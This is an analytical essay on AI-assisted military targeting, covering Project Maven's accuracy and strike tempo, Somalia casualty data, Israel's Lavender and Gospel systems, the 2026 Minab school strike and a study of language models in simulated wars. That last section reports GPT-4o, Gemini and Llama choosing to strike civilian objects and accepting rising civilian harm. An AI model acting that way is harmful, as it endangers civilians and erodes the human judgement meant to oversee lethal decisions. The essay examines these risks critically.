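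Project Maven's first models learned from thousands of hours of drone footage of Somalia, according to Katrina Manson's book on the programme, cited in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026). Their detection accuracy fell below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent, according to Manson's figures, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites from The Intercept. Later figures in Air Force Times put Maven at about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Airwars says that snow, dense foliage and decoys, among other things, hinder it.

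All these figures predate the models in use in 2026, so they are better evidence of how learned models fail than of how often Maven fails now. Decoys matter most for adaptation because an enemy can build more of them once it learns that they work.

A correct detection can also lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The model had correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody still had to judge whether the people in it were a threat.

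### The figure of 20 people against 2,000

Palantir's Maven Smart System shows the models' results and other intelligence on one display. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, during the 2026 war the system also identified the unit best placed to strike each target and generated plans that covered the direction of attack and the munitions.

Supporters of Maven often say that 20 people using it can do targeting work that once took 2,000. The comparison comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, the study compared the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps with the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The study described that cell as "widely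 viewed as the most efficient in U.S. military history".

*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) repeats the figure and dates the corps's achievement to 2022. Probasco also wrote the original study, so this is not a second measurement. The figure compares staff numbers, so it can't show which group made more mistakes. Computers and networks also improved between 2003 and 2022, so the learned models may account for only part of the difference. The first trial, in August 2020, did not go especially well, so the corps evidently needed time to make the system useful.

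The corps's goal was to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. For a staff of 20, that would leave little time for each:

20 people × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 72 seconds

A staff of 2,000 would have two hours of one person's time for each decision. Much of that time would probably be spent copying data between systems, so losing it would not necessarily make decisions worse. But commanders have to choose whether to use the saved time to check targets or to find more of them.

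American forces seem to have chosen more targets after adding learned models. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, which draws on Manson's reporting, says that they went from hitting fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000 with Maven's image recognition. Officials put the figure at 5,000 after language models (learned models that read and write text) were added. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every American combatant command had licences by early 2026.

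### A looser rule in Somalia

Airwars compared alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

If the number of deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians:

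153 × 25 ÷ 64 ≈ 60

So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths go with the larger number of strikes, and the other 19 with more deaths per strike.

Maven could have contributed to both the increase in strikes and the increase in deaths per strike, but a written rule changed at almost the same time. Earlier strikes had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and his administration loosened those requirements and let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. These changes alone could have produced both increases.

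The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the figures can't separate the two causes. Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. A fair test would compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules.

### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

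The argument over Israel's targeting in Gaza also involves thresholds that people set. Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings to attack, and journalists report that another system, Lavender, rates people.

The main account of Lavender is by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They told him that Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it listed as many as 37,000 people. The army had checked a sample of several hundred and found the system right about 90 per cent of the time. At that rate, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people by mistake. One officer said he had spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

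One of Abraham's sources also said that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. A model trained on such data could list a civil defence worker as an operative and still score well in a test that used the same labels.

Commanders controlled the rest, including the threshold for counting someone as an operative. The number of names on the list depended on that threshold, and when commanders lowered it, the list included police and civil defence staff. The officers also said that early in the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and in some cases more than 100 for a senior commander. Those limits, which no model calculated, work like the American casualty cut-off.

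The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definitions and the army's own restrictions. The military has openly acknowledged the Gospel, which it said produces recommendations for a human researcher.

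Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders can rarely tell exactly which technology such systems contain or what part it played in a particular attack. The dispute over Lavender's design is therefore unlikely to end soon. The reported casualty limits are a separate issue, because if commanders did allow 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, even a list without errors could have led to thousands of deaths.

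### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. UN and Iranian officials have put it at 168 or more. American officials have confirmed to reporters that the United States was involved, but the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

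The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. By 2026 the school had its own website.

Just Security reports that a preliminary military inquiry traced the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database behind the no-strike lists. A Chinese summary of later American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that commercial images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, and more than six years later the correction had still not reached the people who needed it.

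The military reportedly had later chances to catch the mistake. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says three sources told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* cites a Washington Post report that staff had added hundreds of locations to possible target lists in the weeks before the war, though it was unclear whether the school was among them.

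The pace of the attack made checking harder. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. Suppose a fresh check of each target takes an analyst half an hour:

1,000 × 0.5 = 500 hours

Twenty analysts would need 25 hours each, longer than that first day of strikes. But the United States had been preparing targets in Iran for years and could have checked many of them before the war, so the tempo of the strikes doesn't explain why a record stayed wrong from 2019 to 2026.

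Officials have given different accounts of AI's part in the strike. In March, they told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the error probably came from a common human mistake. They also said that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes a larger role, in which Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

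According to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, Bloomberg reported in September that the Pentagon's investigators also blamed excessive reliance on Maven. Some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. If staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data were good, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias.

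| Alleged failure | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| The database still listed the site as military | Stored data |
| The analyst's 2019 note was in an unconnected system | Stored data |
| Officers ignored warnings to re-verify old intelligence | Procedure |
| The Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff | Procedure and staffing |
| Staff expected Maven to flag outdated information | How people used a system containing AI |
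| Forces struck too many targets to check each one | Procedure, at a pace that AI made possible |

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) attributes the point about staffing to the same unreleased review. None of these accounts describes a learned model that classified the school as a military building. An older rule-based system using the same database could have made the same mistake, though probably in a smaller first-day attack.

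The Pentagon began its formal investigation in March. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. The public account therefore comes mostly from unnamed officials, some of whom may want to protect their own part of the organisation.

Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that grave civilian harm should trigger a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting. The Pentagon instead made Maven a permanent programme in March, while the investigation was open. An audit could have helped, but only if it also covered the intelligence database. Switching off Maven alone would have left the school's record uncorrected.

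Learned models could also have helped to prevent the strike. They are well suited to comparing new satellite images with old ones, and a model might have detected the football pitch. Larry Lewis, who worked on both American studies of civilian casualties, told O'Connor that such casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said AI that copies existing procedures can produce the same errors faster, and that militaries rarely get tools for preventing civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

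### Language models in simulated wars

Language models also carry assumptions from the text they learned from and their later training. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested how GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets in 90 simulated crises set in three regions. The models acted for nations and selected military actions over several turns. Drinkall counted how often they attacked civilian objects and used a simulated casualty value to measure how much civilian harm they accepted.

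All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. The models also differed from each other:

| | Civilian strikes per simulation | Average casualty value |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 3.47 | 28.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 | 17.6 |

Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is also a choice about acceptable legal and moral risk. That seems right, and a buyer could easily make that second choice without noticing. In this test, replacing one model with the other changed the number of civilian strikes almost fourfold, although the rules of engagement stayed the same.

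The test can't show how a military system would behave. Drinkall used publicly available models and presents the work as a proof of concept. Military versions may have extra training, and a real headquarters would set written limits on them and require human approvals. The study also didn't test Claude, which is reportedly used in Maven, or any of the leading models of late 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Its numbers are out of date, but forces could run the same kind of test on each new model before using it.

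Written limits would prevent some of these choices. A rule that rejects any plan to attack a civilian object would have blocked the strikes Drinkall counted, because the simulation recorded which objects were civilian. At Minab, the database reportedly recorded the school as military, so the same rule would have allowed the attack.

### Faster adaptation and faster mistakes

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that learned tools help forces adapt. They examined resupplying artillery units with ammunition and planning each day's air missions. Air planners normally work on a 72-hour cycle, so a plan can be three days old when the aircraft take off. They think AI could greatly shorten this cycle. They also want staff to be able to add new sources of data during an operation and rearrange their own displays and procedures, with software engineers working beside them. FalconView's history supports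 having engineers close by, since pilots improved the software quickly when they could work directly with its programmers.

The two tools they propose don't exist yet, so the benefits are estimates. The main obstacle they expect is access to data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The same kind of problem kept the analyst's note about the Minab school from the people choosing targets. Without better records, faster planning would mean acting sooner on old information. Connecting the records would help a force notice change sooner, whatever kind of software it used.

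Critics worry more about the people who approve the results. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not guarantee control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence behind each target.

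Summers (2026) adds in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that a lawful attack can still be unwise. In British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether to carry it out. No fixed rule can settle whether to carry out a strike, because the answer may depend on allies or on a future peace settlement. Summers wants governments to agree, before they finish integrating the software, which judgements will stay with people. That would be easier than returning those judgements to people after headquarters had cut the staff who used to make them.

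Feldstein also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of attacks with military success. After one month, American forces had struck about 13,000 targets in Iran. By July, according to Axios, the head of Central Command had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted. In late November, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.
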